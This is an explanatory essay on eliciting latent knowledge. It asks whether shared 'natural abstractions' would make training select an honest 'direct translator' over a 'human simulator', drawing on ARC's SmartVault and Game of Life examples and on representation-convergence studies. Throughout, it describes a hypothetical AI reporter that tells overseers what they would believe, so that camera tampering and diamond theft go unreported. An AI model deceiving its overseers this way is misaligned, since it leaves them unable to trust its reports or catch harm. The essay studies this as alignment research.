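# Natural abstraction and honest reporting: whether shared concepts would make training find the direct translator

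## Two reporters that fit the same training data

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its trainers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on aligning powerful AI systems with human intentions. When ARC published the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

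How hard that is may depend on how similar the two models are. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different learners in the same world converge on largely the same concepts. An AI that has learned to predict the world would then have something close to our notions of a tree, a thief or a diamond, and a faithful map from its concepts to ours would exist. But training finds a map that fits the training examples, and an unfaithful map can fit all of them too.

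### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them. The AI's main part is the predictor, a model trained to forecast future camera footage from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. The AI searches over many action sequences and carries out one whose forecast footage looks good to people.

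Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake. Another might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond on its pedestal while a thief carries the real one away. The footage looks perfect either way, and the owner approves the plan. The predictor "knows" about the swap or the tampering in the sense that it could forecast the footage correctly only because something in its internal computation tracked what happened. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally. They consider only plain questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether a thief quickly swapped the diamond for a fake and ran off. They don't count a thief replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years as a fair test case.

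More cameras would help for a while, but a sufficiently clever plan could fool those too. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" instead looks for a way to train a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

People cannot label the hard cases for the reporter, because they would often get the answer wrong, but they can label easy ones. The trainers could create easy cases by letting a weak AI run the vault. A person can follow its plans from the video and the list of actions. It may sometimes try to tamper with the camera, but so crudely that every viewer notices. People answer questions about these episodes, and the trainers fit the reporter to their answers using gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors.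 The trainers hope that a reporter that is right about the easy cases will still be right when a stronger AI runs the vault and nobody can follow its plans.

### Two ways to fill in the human's model

To work out what such a reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows. An arrow from "the thief cuts the power" to "the camera goes dark" means that the second depends on the first. For each node, the net gives the probability of every possible value, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Together, these probabilities determine how likely every combination of node values is. Inference means setting some nodes to their observed values and calculating the probability of each value of the others. This can take a lot of computation, because it amounts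 to finding what best explains the observations.

The predictor's net has nodes for the action sequence and for the first and second parts of the video. It also has other nodes, possibly a huge number, which could represent anything from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a wire. The human net has the same video and action nodes but uses its own nodes for the rest of the world. An ontology mismatch is a difference between the variables the two nets use to model the world, and good predictions do not rule it out. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) repeat a point popularized by the philosopher W. V. Quine, that two models can agree on every observation and have radically different internals.

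ARC acknowledges that no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net. But it wants a training method that works whatever the predictor's internal structure, so one simple case in which a method fails is enough to rule that method out.

The desired reporter, the direct translator, maps what the predictor represents into human concepts and uses them to answer questions. Suppose the human net has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a separate node for each point in space, recording what occupies it. The direct translator searches the points for the diamond, checks which of the human values covers its position, and sets the human node to that value.

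The reporter they fear is the human simulator, which answers with what a person would believe after seeing the same observations. It copies only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part from the predictor's net into the human net. It then infers all the other nodes in the human net, as a person would.

Both reporters fill in the human net and read the answer off it. The direct translator fills it in with what the person should believe, given everything the predictor has inferred, while the human simulator fills it in with what the person would believe. Here is how they answer "Is the diamond still in the room?"

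| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No |
| The thief takes it after crude tampering that any viewer notices | Yes | No | No |
| The thief takes it after tampering that no viewer can detect | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers wherever people can judge the case, so they have exactly the same loss, which measures how badly a reporter's answers fit the labels. It is not obvious which one gradient descent would find. If it finds the human simulator, the owner still has a system that approves any plan good enough to fool the camera.

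This tie generously assumes that the labels contain no systematic errors, meaning human mistakes that a model of the human could predict. The human simulator reproduces such errors and the direct translator does not, so data containing them favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set these errors aside, partly because the problem looks hard enough without them.

Better data does not easily distinguish the two reporters either. Suppose a person tampers with the camera in a way that would fool an ordinary observer, and then labels the footage themselves. A reporter that imitates the observer gets those cases wrong. But a reporter that does the best inference it can in the human net, and so checks every trick a human could have thought of, gets them right whenever the predictor has detected the trick. It would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands. In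 *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a 2022 contest for new training strategies, ARC told entrants it suspected that better data alone would not solve ELK. A solution would probably need a loss that depends on the reporter's internal structure as well as its answers.

### Whether a faithful map exists, and whether training selects it

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, splits the hypothesis into three claims. First, for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away from it. Second, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Third, a wide variety of learning systems arrive at approximately the same summaries. A gear, for example, contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the angle through which the gear has turned. On this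 view, a learner built quite differently from a human brain would also end up using that angle. Wentworth presents the hypothesis as an empirical claim that still needs testing. Wentworth and Lorell have since listed some evidence for it: babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already singled out the likely referents, and neural networks seem to contain a good deal of interpretable structure. They also prove that a translation exists for one class of hidden variables, which they call natural latents.

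In the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader objected to the strong form because languages, cultures and rival schools within a single science use different abstractions, even though human brains are nearly alike. The reader proposed separating a "useful" abstraction hypothesis, on which compact and predictive summaries exist, from a "unique" one, on which there is a single natural set of them. Wentworth replied that minds need not all use the same abstractions, and that islanders near the equator who never encounter snow will have no concept of it. He claims that natural abstractions are discrete, so two people who both have an intuitive notion of snow will not have slightly different notions. That would help ELK considerably, provided that the predictor's concepts include the ones in our questions. It would not matter if the predictor had many other concepts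 too, since the owner of a vault asks about things like diamonds and cameras.

All of this concerns whether a faithful map exists. We would need a separate argument to show that training selects it, because the human simulator is also a well-defined map from the predictor's variables to the human's, which first maps the predictor's variables to the footage and then the footage to the human's variables.

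ARC doubts that training would select the direct translator. In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues admitted that they could not precisely specify the translating functions, or even explain why one should expect them to exist. Their intuition was that both nets predict well because each corresponds to reality, so one could translate from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the human's net. In the contest rules, ARC went further and asked entrants to imagine two nets that reflect the same underlying reality, with "a way to map between them". ARC said it worried that a search for any such mapping would find the human simulator. A proof that AI systems share our concepts would therefore, on its own, only establish something ARC had already assumed.

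Such a proof might still give some information about how long the map is. The hard cases that ARC set for entrants include mismatches so severe that a specification of the translation becomes very complex, and the natural abstraction hypothesis bears directly on these cases.

### The lengths to compare

Length matters because training favours some of the reporters that fit the data over others. Infinitely many reporters fit, including one that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it says "banana". Christiano and colleagues dismiss this reporter on the ground that realistic training would avoid it. For that to be true, training must have some preference for simple solutions. The preference may come from the training procedure itself or from a regulariser, a penalty that trainers add to the loss to favour one kind of solution. A simplicity argument for honest reporting applies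 the same preference to the two serious candidates, so if they have equal loss and the direct translator is simpler, training should settle on the direct translator.

"Simpler" needs a definite meaning for this to work. One candidate is description length given the predictor: the number of bits needed to specify a reporter to someone who already has the predictor. That person can run the predictor and read every variable in it, so the description has to cover only what the reporter does with them. Writing P for the predictor, the trainers look for the reporter r that minimises

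loss(r) + λ × length(r | P)

where λ is a positive number that sets how heavily length weighs against errors. With perfect labels the two losses are equal and cancel. The direct translator then wins exactly when the difference

Δ = length(direct translator | P) − length(human simulator | P)

is below zero, whatever the value of λ. With systematic label errors the condition is stricter: the extra loss that the direct translator incurs by being right where the labels are wrong must be smaller than λ times the number of bits it saves.

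The two reporters' descriptions have much in common. Each reporter has to interpret the question and get from the nodes of the human net to an answer, so the bits for that cancel in Δ. The direct translator also needs a function for each human node that the questions touch, to compute the node's value from the predictor's variables. The human simulator needs the human net with all its probabilities, an inference procedure, and the place in the predictor where the footage appears. Intuitively, the functions should be shorter to describe than what the simulator needs. Christiano and colleagues say so too, but they deny that this is guaranteed, because the functions can grow with the predictor while the human net stays the same size.

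Either reporter's description can be shortened by reusing what the predictor already contains. A variable that tracks the diamond's position spares the direct translator most of the work of locating the diamond. But the predictor also has to predict people, so it probably contains a good model of human behaviour, which the human simulator could reuse. If both descriptions shrink by the same amount, Δ does not change.

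Whether shared concepts change which reporter training favors depends on how much they shorten each one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the direct translator takes 120,000 bits and the human simulator takes 100,000. If shared concepts cut the direct translator to 90,000 bits and leave the human simulator unchanged, training favors the direct translator instead. If they cut it only to 110,000, training still favors the human simulator, even though the direct translator has become shorter.

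Nobody can measure these lengths for a real network, so trainers use stand-ins. The complexity penalty in Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, with λ set to 0.1, and they say this is probably not the most realistic choice. Another stand-in is early stopping, which ends training before the network can build anything elaborate. An argument about Δ applies to training only to the extent that such measures track length. Within that limit, the question is whether the concepts a capable predictor shares with people make the direct translator shorter than the human simulator, or only shorter than it would otherwise have been.

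## The view that shared concepts make honest translation the simpler solution

The case for the direct translator rests on the intuition that defining human concepts in the predictor's terms takes fewer bits than specifying a whole human model. The translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. This led Christiano and colleagues to think that a complexity penalty might be enough to avoid the simulator.

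The translator's advantage in simplicity grows when the questions are narrow. Christiano and colleagues suggest training a reporter only to say which locations contain diamonds, or even to answer a single fixed question. The translator would then need definitions of only a few concepts. The simulator would still need the human model, because what a person believes about the diamond depends on how they interpret the thief, the camera and everything else in the footage.

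If no concept takes more than c bits to define in the predictor's terms, the direct translator needs at most k × c bits for a question that involves k concepts, plus the parts both reporters share. The simulator's length barely depends on k. So the translator is shorter as long as k × c is less than the length of the human model and its inference procedure.

ARC objects that these definitions can grow with the predictor, which would leave c with no obvious upper limit. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that models the world in terms of low-level physics, and a reporter that has to say how many people are in the room. Every layer between the two descriptions, from rigid bodies down through molecules and atoms to fields, could lengthen the definition of a person. They concede that the example isn't particularly realistic and that the definition could not grow forever, since the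 physical world has finite complexity. But they find it plausible that translation is already quite complex for existing neural networks.

### A ceiling that may hold in practice

Leo Gao, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested that even if no method solves ELK in the worst case, natural abstractions could keep the complexity of direct translators bounded in practice, because the predictor's ontology may turn out not to be so different from ours. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* gives the example of the concept of what is actually a tree. Because some abstractions are more universal than others, this concept might be useful in the predictor's own reasoning, or easy to map from it. With sufficiently powerful supervision, reading off the predictor's best guess about the world might then be simpler for a reporter. This possibility accounts for a sizeable part of Gao's remaining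 optimism.

Wentworth makes the same connection between shared concepts and the length of the translation in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). He writes that if natural abstraction basically works, most human concepts have a faithful translation into the AI's ontology, and the translation isn't very long. If natural abstraction fails, the translation is long, and in an extreme case it might not fit in the system.

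Christiano and colleagues mention a predictor with 10 trillion nodes. Picking out one of them takes 44 bits, because 44 yes-or-no choices can distinguish more than 17 trillion things. If a single node tracks whether the diamond is in the vault, the translator needs little more than those 44 bits. If the answer instead depends on a million nodes that follow no pattern, listing them one by one takes 44 million bits. Making the predictor a thousand times larger would add only about ten bits in the single-node case, so a shared concept still takes few bits to locate as predictors grow. In real networks, a concept may correspond to a weighted combination of many internal numbers, but the same reasoning applies if the combination is simple.

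### Burns's list of answers

Collin Burns, another AI researcher, has offered a different reason to think that the honest answer is simple to specify. His argument concerns only the problem of separating what is actually true from what people think is true inside a given model. As Gao reports it, Burns imagines a list of correct answers to questions that people cannot answer today, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics, is true. If such a list would in theory be enough to identify the direct translator, then the list specifies it, and the translator cannot be much more complex than the list.

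The list could be short. Suppose, for illustration, that the predictor contains a million features that might stand for truth and that each question rules out half of the remaining candidates. Twenty answers would then reduce the million to about one. The first question that people get wrong would rule out a feature that stands for human opinion. A full specification would also need the questions and a program that searches the predictor for the matching feature, but neither has to grow in proportion to the predictor.

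Gao calls this an excellent argument and finds it plausible that the direct translator has low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program could produce it, however long the program takes to run. But Gao replies that this kind of simplicity can be trivial. The solution to an extremely hard but solvable problem is only as complex as the problem's statement, yet finding it may take a tremendous amount of computation. For example, "the prime factors of this number" is a short description even when the factors would take centuries to find. Similarly, a translator with a short specification could still be enormous when written out as a neural network, so it might be extremely hard for gradient descent to find in practice.

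Gao illustrates this with a person in a room with a computer that simulates every molecule to forecast the camera footage. The person understands that we want to know what actually happened, but still has to comprehend the simulation and extract the answer from it. If a translator is complex and no training case requires it, training may never produce it.

This reply is strongest when the predictor lacks our concepts. If the predictor has already computed whether the diamond is in the vault, the reporter can look up the answer, and a short program is nearly the same thing as a small network. Burns's argument therefore applies to training mainly when Gao's hope is also right. The argument also limits only the translator's length, so the human simulator could be even shorter.

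### The evidence that networks share concepts

Most of the evidence on shared concepts comes from comparing neural networks. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation or an embedding. Each network has its own coordinates, so researchers compare which inputs each network places close together, rather than comparing the lists number by number.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main measure counts mutual nearest neighbours. For each input i, it takes the k closest other inputs according to network A, written N_A(i), and the k closest according to network B, written N_B(i). The score is

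average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

It is 1 when the two networks agree on every neighbour.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models using photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks agreed more with one another than weak models did. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched a vision model's arrangement of the images. But the score for this match reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

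They also infer that when two representations align, the function from one to the other should be simple and easy to obtain. That would keep c small if one of the representations were human. But they have little direct evidence about people. They show that the distances between colours in language models roughly match the layout of colours in human perception, and they cite earlier work that found similarities between networks and brains. They also warn that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could produce humanlike representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

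*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to people. If brains share the representation that models are approaching, then larger models, models trained on more varied tasks and models that handle several kinds of input should all match brain data more closely. This prediction is closer to what ELK needs because it compares models with people. But a match on ordinary text or images would not show that a network and a person agree about a diamond when tampering has fooled the person.

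### Translation without matched examples

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went beyond neighbour scores and built a translator between models that turn passages of text into embeddings. Their method, vec2vec, receives a million embeddings from each of two models, computed from two sets of texts that don't overlap. It learns to map both sets of embeddings into a common space and out again. One part of the training pushes translated embeddings to resemble real ones from the target model. Other parts require that an embedding translated there and back return to where it started, and that translation preserve the similarities between embeddings.

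Jha and colleagues compared each translation with 8,192 genuine embeddings from the target model. They recorded how often the correct embedding was the closest to the translation, and its average rank, where 1 is perfect and about 4,096 is chance. They also measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In the table, Granite, GTR, E5 and GTE are text models, while CLIP learned from both text and images.

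| Translation | Test texts | Cosine similarity | Correct one closest | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |
| E5 to GTR | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.74 | 82% | 2.56 |
| Granite to GTR | Medical records | 0.74 | 60% | 23.38 |
| E5 to GTR | Medical records | 0.66 | 1% | 1,029.64 |
| Granite to CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.78 | 35% | 226.62 |
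| GTE to CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.62 | 0% | 3,233.41 |

The first two rows are impressive because, without translation, the correct embedding in both cases ranked no better than chance. But the method had trained only on questions and Wikipedia answers, and it became much less reliable on medical records. Cosine similarity understates this drop. For translation from E5 to GTR, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.66, while the share of correct matches fell from 82% to 1%. This pattern is worrying for an honest reporter, because the translator has to work in the situations that its training did not cover.

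The method was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several training runs. A later project, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the same kind of task. If a linear map is good enough, translation needs few parameters by the standards of neural networks. A map between two 768-dimensional spaces has about 590,000 coefficients, while several of the models Jha and colleagues translated have 109 million parameters.

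All of this tests agreement between models that learned from human writing. Translating into human concepts the same way would require a large collection of embeddings from a human mind, which nobody has.

### Disputes over how much converges

Later work has questioned how far the convergence goes. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out two ways larger networks can look more similar than they are. Some similarity measures give unrelated representations a positive score, and the score rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best score tends to be higher even if the networks share nothing.

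To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the data so that captions no longer belong to their images, and recompute the score many times. This gives a threshold τ that unrelated pairs exceed at most 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, an observed score s becomes

max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

When they report the best match across layers, they also take the best match in each shuffled version, so the threshold includes the same advantage from picking the best.

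Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images and captions. One measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities across the dataset. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which inputs they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

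*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the contrast between the two kinds of measure is hard to interpret because they differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for taking the best match across layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so the question of global convergence remains open. They also find that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably across independently trained models. This is a problem for a strong natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that a wide variety of learners will reach the same concepts.

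In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between images and captions with far more possible neighbours and found much less agreement. A vision model and a language model scored 0.135 for agreement on the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, but only 0.008 among 15 million. Scores for pairs of models that handled the same kind of input stayed stable as the collection grew, so size alone does not explain the fall.

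A small collection contains few close matches, so two models can agree because nothing better is available. In a large one, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption to one about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues always counted the closest 1% of the collection as neighbours, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. The trend towards more agreement in stronger language models also levelled off for recent models.

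Part of this disagreement may come from the data, because a caption may not mention a car's pose. Huh and colleagues had found that more detailed captions raised agreement, and they expected two models to agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information. But Koepke and colleagues report that richer captions did not produce agreement on the details. Such details matter for the SmartVault, because a diamond and a good fake belong to the same broad category and the owner needs to know which one is on the pedestal.

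Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these results as a whole. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation, and that similarity alone cannot establish that two networks represent the same thing. The most reasonable reading is that current networks share a good deal of coarse structure, which supports the case for the translator more strongly for questions about broad categories than for fine distinctions.

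An ELK predictor also differs from most of the networks in these studies because it forecasts what will happen after a sequence of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studies such networks and notes that earlier research on convergence had largely not examined them.

### Whether concepts stay human as capability grows

Even strong agreement among today's networks might not last. Gao expects a predictor's ontology to move further from ours as the predictor becomes more capable, especially beyond human level. He reasons that human concepts cannot be optimal in the limit, where the best way to predict a room would be something like simulating every air molecule. AI concepts may resemble ours over some range of capability, but this would help only if the range included the systems that are dangerous. Gao therefore warns against relying too much on a trend towards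 natural concepts in larger models, because it could reverse before models become powerful enough to matter.

He also doubts that learning from human language guarantees human concepts. Language models predict text in fragments called tokens. One common scheme has four separate tokens for "tree", depending on capitalization and whether a space comes before it, yet the different meanings of "tree" share those tokens. A network can become very good at this strange task without thinking as people do.

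Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to cause human extinction, put the objection more strongly in 2022, when he called AI thought "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth sees this as the main difference between their views and thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about it.

In a 2024 reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky expected noticeable overlap in the concepts that an AI uses purely to predict the natural world, and said he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap in concepts about actions and what one can do with things, and the largest differences in reflective concepts such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. An AI that never experiences effort might lack that concept and instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method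 work on them. A later comment in the same discussion lists "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not reflective.

On this account, the vault is a favourable case because whether a diamond is on a pedestal is a physical fact, and tracking it should help a predictor make accurate predictions. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that answers to plain questions like this one would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, because people could put off harder questions about what they want. But the researchers also want to know whether the people on camera are acting normally or whether tiny computers are controlling some of their neurons. An AI's own concepts may match "acting normally" less closely than they match "diamond".

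Other participants in the discussion offered two replies. One was that an AI needs some grasp of reflective human concepts to predict people, because people act on them. It could learn what humans find easy to understand just as a person could learn this about an alien species. The other was that an AI with a completely incompatible ontology would not understand our books or equations, so it would have to rediscover all of our science slowly by experiment. This makes translation less likely to fail completely for an AI that learns from human writing. But the translation could still be long, because an AI could understand our textbooks and still make its best predictions using other concepts.

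Gao's limiting case is also less decisive than it looks, because no real predictor can simulate every molecule in a room. A real predictor has to rely on summaries, and Wentworth expects these to be the ones people already use. Gao could answer that a more powerful predictor can use summaries that people never discovered. The experiments can't settle this, because they compare models that learned mostly from human text and images, and they provide little evidence about systems that predict the world much better than people do.

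### Convergence and the choice of reporter

None of the convergence experiments trains a reporter, so they are only indirect evidence about which reporter training selects. If networks share our concepts, c is smaller and the direct translator is shorter. But the sign of Δ, the difference in length between the two reporters, also depends on the simulator's length. The predictor also needs a concept of what people judge to be a tree, which Gao thinks is more useful for predicting their behaviour than a concept of what is actually a tree.

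These two concepts are hard to distinguish using ordinary test data, because in a typical photograph, whatever people take for a tree is a tree. A network that groups images by what is there will give each image almost the same neighbours as a network that groups them by what people would say is there. A high score is therefore compatible with either concept being the shared one. The two concepts differ only when appearances deceive people, and a standard collection of images and captions is not designed to include such cases.

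One idea from Huh and colleagues directly concerns which solution training selects. They suggest that deep networks are biased towards simple fits, that this bias grows with size, and that it helps to explain convergence. If they are right, larger reporters will be more strongly biased towards whichever solution is simpler, which means a larger λ in the notation used earlier. With perfect labels, a larger λ makes training more likely to find the shorter reporter, but it doesn't affect which reporter is shorter.

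## The view that training can miss a translation that exists

ARC's case against relying on simplicity could hold even if AI systems use familiar concepts. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that advanced systems will think in familiar ways, but they want a training method that would still work if those systems don't. They reject the complexity penalty because they can describe a predictor for which training with the penalty would produce the human simulator, even though a direct translator exists.

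### The search for a single failure

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as fitting the reporter to human answers about easy cases. The breaker describes a world where the strategy might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people answer questions. The builder says which reporter they hope to get in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can then argue that training would find the good reporter, or press the breaker for details until the description of the world becomes inconsistent. If the builder succeeds, the breaker has to describe another world; otherwise, the builder has to propose another strategy.

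The breaker's world may be very unlikely, as long as it is logically consistent and physically possible. But the failure must be blatant, meaning that the model understands the question, gives a clearly false answer, and knows that it is false. For example, the breaker wins if the reporter answers that the diamond is still in the room even though the predictor has inferred that a thief will leave a fake.

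The researchers chose this standard because they fear that a method that works for AI at about human level might stop working soon afterwards, before anyone could develop a replacement. The failure may also be hard to study until the danger is close, so there might be little warning. They also chose it because they can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one.

Under this standard, natural abstraction would defeat the breaker if someone proved that every good predictor must share our concepts. Evidence that most predictors share them is not enough, because the breaker needs only one that doesn't. In its contest rules, ARC listed the difficulties in its imagined worlds and told entrants to handle all of them at once, or argue that some are impossible or inconsistent with one another. It also advised anyone proposing a regulariser to have in mind at least one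 concrete case with all of these difficulties in which the regulariser favours the direct translator.

### How the translator outgrows the simulator

The breaker's argument against a complexity penalty starts with the human simulator, which barely lengthens as the predictor grows, because the human net stays the same and only the pointer to the footage gets slightly longer.

The human net includes what people know today and whatever they could learn with the help of AI assistants that fit within a limited computing budget, so better assistance makes h larger. But Christiano and colleagues see no reason to expect human science and gradient descent to produce the same knowledge for the same effort. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, with a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could take far more compute to train.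 The breaker may therefore assume that the predictor knows things that even the improved human net leaves out.

The case for the translator assumed that each of the k concepts in a question takes at most c bits to define, however large the predictor is. The breaker denies that c is fixed. Let c(n) be the number of bits needed to define the hardest of these concepts when the predictor has n nodes. If the translator cannot get the answer without that concept, it needs at least c(n) bits. If c(n) grows without limit while h stays fixed, the translator will be longer than the simulator at some n. This is true even when k is 1, so asking narrow questions can at most increase the predictor size at which this happens.

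In the example of counting the people in a room, each layer of physics adds to c(n). If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the translator can look for bodies with roughly the right shape and movements. If the predictor represents only molecules, the translator must also specify which collections of molecules make up such a body. If it represents only atoms, the translator must also define molecules, and if it represents only fields, the translator must also define atoms as patterns in a field.

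These definitions form a chain, so the translator's length is at most the sum of their lengths. That may be manageable, because the translator needs to define an atom only once, and every concept built out of atoms can use the same definition. If this kind of mismatch occurred, Christiano and colleagues expect that a suitable regulariser could pick out the translation relatively easily. They use physics mainly as a simple picture of something they expect to be messier.

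### A worked example in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues give a more precise example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor uses these rules to assign a probability to each possible history of the whole grid. It then discards the histories that conflict with its observations and forecasts from the rest.

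The people in this world can see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain changes in these counts in terms of objects. One kind of object has size 5 and moves diagonally, another has size 4 and stays still, and larger "active" regions sometimes decay into these or emit them. A typical question is how likely a certain object is to be at a certain place and time.

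The direct translator needs a dictionary that gives the pattern of cells for each object. To answer a question, it adds up the probability of all the histories in which that pattern appears at the right place and time. The human simulator works out the counts that people would see and infers the objects from them. Instead of the patterns, it needs information about how the objects behave, including their sizes, their speeds and how often one turns into another.

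As the objects are made of more cells, the dictionary grows in proportion to the number of cells, because it has to record each whole pattern. The rules for how objects behave grow more slowly. The table illustrates this with invented figures. It assumes five kinds of object, each filling a square, with one bit per cell in the dictionary. The simulator starts at 10,000 bits and needs extra bits only to write down larger sizes.

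| Width of each object | Direct translator's dictionary | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cells | 45 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 10 cells | 500 bits | 10,015 bits |
| 45 cells | 10,125 bits | 10,035 bits |
| 1,000 cells | 5,000,000 bits | 10,080 bits |

The translator is far shorter than the simulator for small objects and far longer for large ones, although the question and the labels are the same. With perfect labels, both reporters fit the data, so a penalty on length would lead training to the translator in the first two rows and the simulator in the last two.

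The result depends on an assumption that one could challenge, which is that the patterns are too irregular for the dictionary to compress. A large pattern might have a much shorter description if it repeats a small one or can be identified from a few facts about its behaviour. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the translator could end up longer.

The predictor must also have no variables for the objects. A system that goes through every history of the grid would naturally lack them, but no real system could do this for a large grid, just as none could simulate every molecule in a room. If the predictor tracked the diagonal mover as a single thing, as we would expect under the natural abstraction hypothesis, the translator could use that variable instead of the pattern. The dictionary would then stop growing with the number of cells.

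### Mismatches that have no layers

A predictor could also lack our concepts because it works at a higher level than we do. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles about memes and sociology, without considering what any individual believes or wants. One could translate these principles into claims about individuals, and the AI should be able to predict what individuals say. But training might find a reporter that gives these predictions of what people say rather than one that recovers the facts about them.

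They worry most about a mismatch that does not consist of higher or lower levels at all, and may not involve anything a person would recognise as an abstraction. They guess, for example, that rules about how to think could be interwoven with beliefs about the world, or that the predictor might reason directly about a tangle of correlations that captures important regularities but has no hierarchy. They suspect the real case would be something we lack the language to describe.

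This is harder for the translator than a change in physics, because there might be no single definition that works everywhere. The contest rules describe predictors in which a single human concept depends on a fixed fraction of all the nodes. ARC uses this to argue that translation could take a lot of computation, but it could also make the translator's description long. If those nodes follow no pattern, the translator has to list them one by one, and doubling the size of the predictor more than doubles the length of the list.

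The 2021 report offers little evidence for messy mismatches. Christiano and colleagues note that researchers who look inside large language models find some structures they recognise and many they don't. They accept that these models may mostly use human concepts that nobody has found in them yet. They also think models may do some of their thinking in ways that have no short explanation, and that this may become more common as models pass human ability. The later work on representations gives more support to the first possibility, at least for broad categories, but it doesn't rule out the second, because two networks could share an unfamiliar way of organising the details.

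Messiness could also delay the problem. Christiano and colleagues give a caricature in which a method that works for tidy predictors with up to a billion parameters might work for messy ones with up to a trillion, because most of the messy predictors' parameters would not belong to one unified model of the world. A complexity penalty could therefore keep working for some time before it failed, and the worst-case method is meant to guard against this pattern.

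### How complex the translator can be relative to the predictor

In the contest rules, ARC described the mismatches as "arbitrarily severe". A reader took this to mean that the direct translator could take arbitrarily more computation than the predictor, and concluded that ELK would be intractable. ARC replied that it had not meant this. The translator can become arbitrarily complex as predictors do, but ARC does not think the translator can be arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor. It gave the example of a translator that always has 0.1% of the predictor's complexity.

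The reasoning starts from ARC's informal account of knowledge, in which a predictor knows a fact only if it uses the fact to make better predictions. The predictor's computation therefore already uses whatever the translator has to recover. ARC saw some hope that the translator's complexity need not exceed the complexity of that part of the predictor plus an amount that depends only on the human model.

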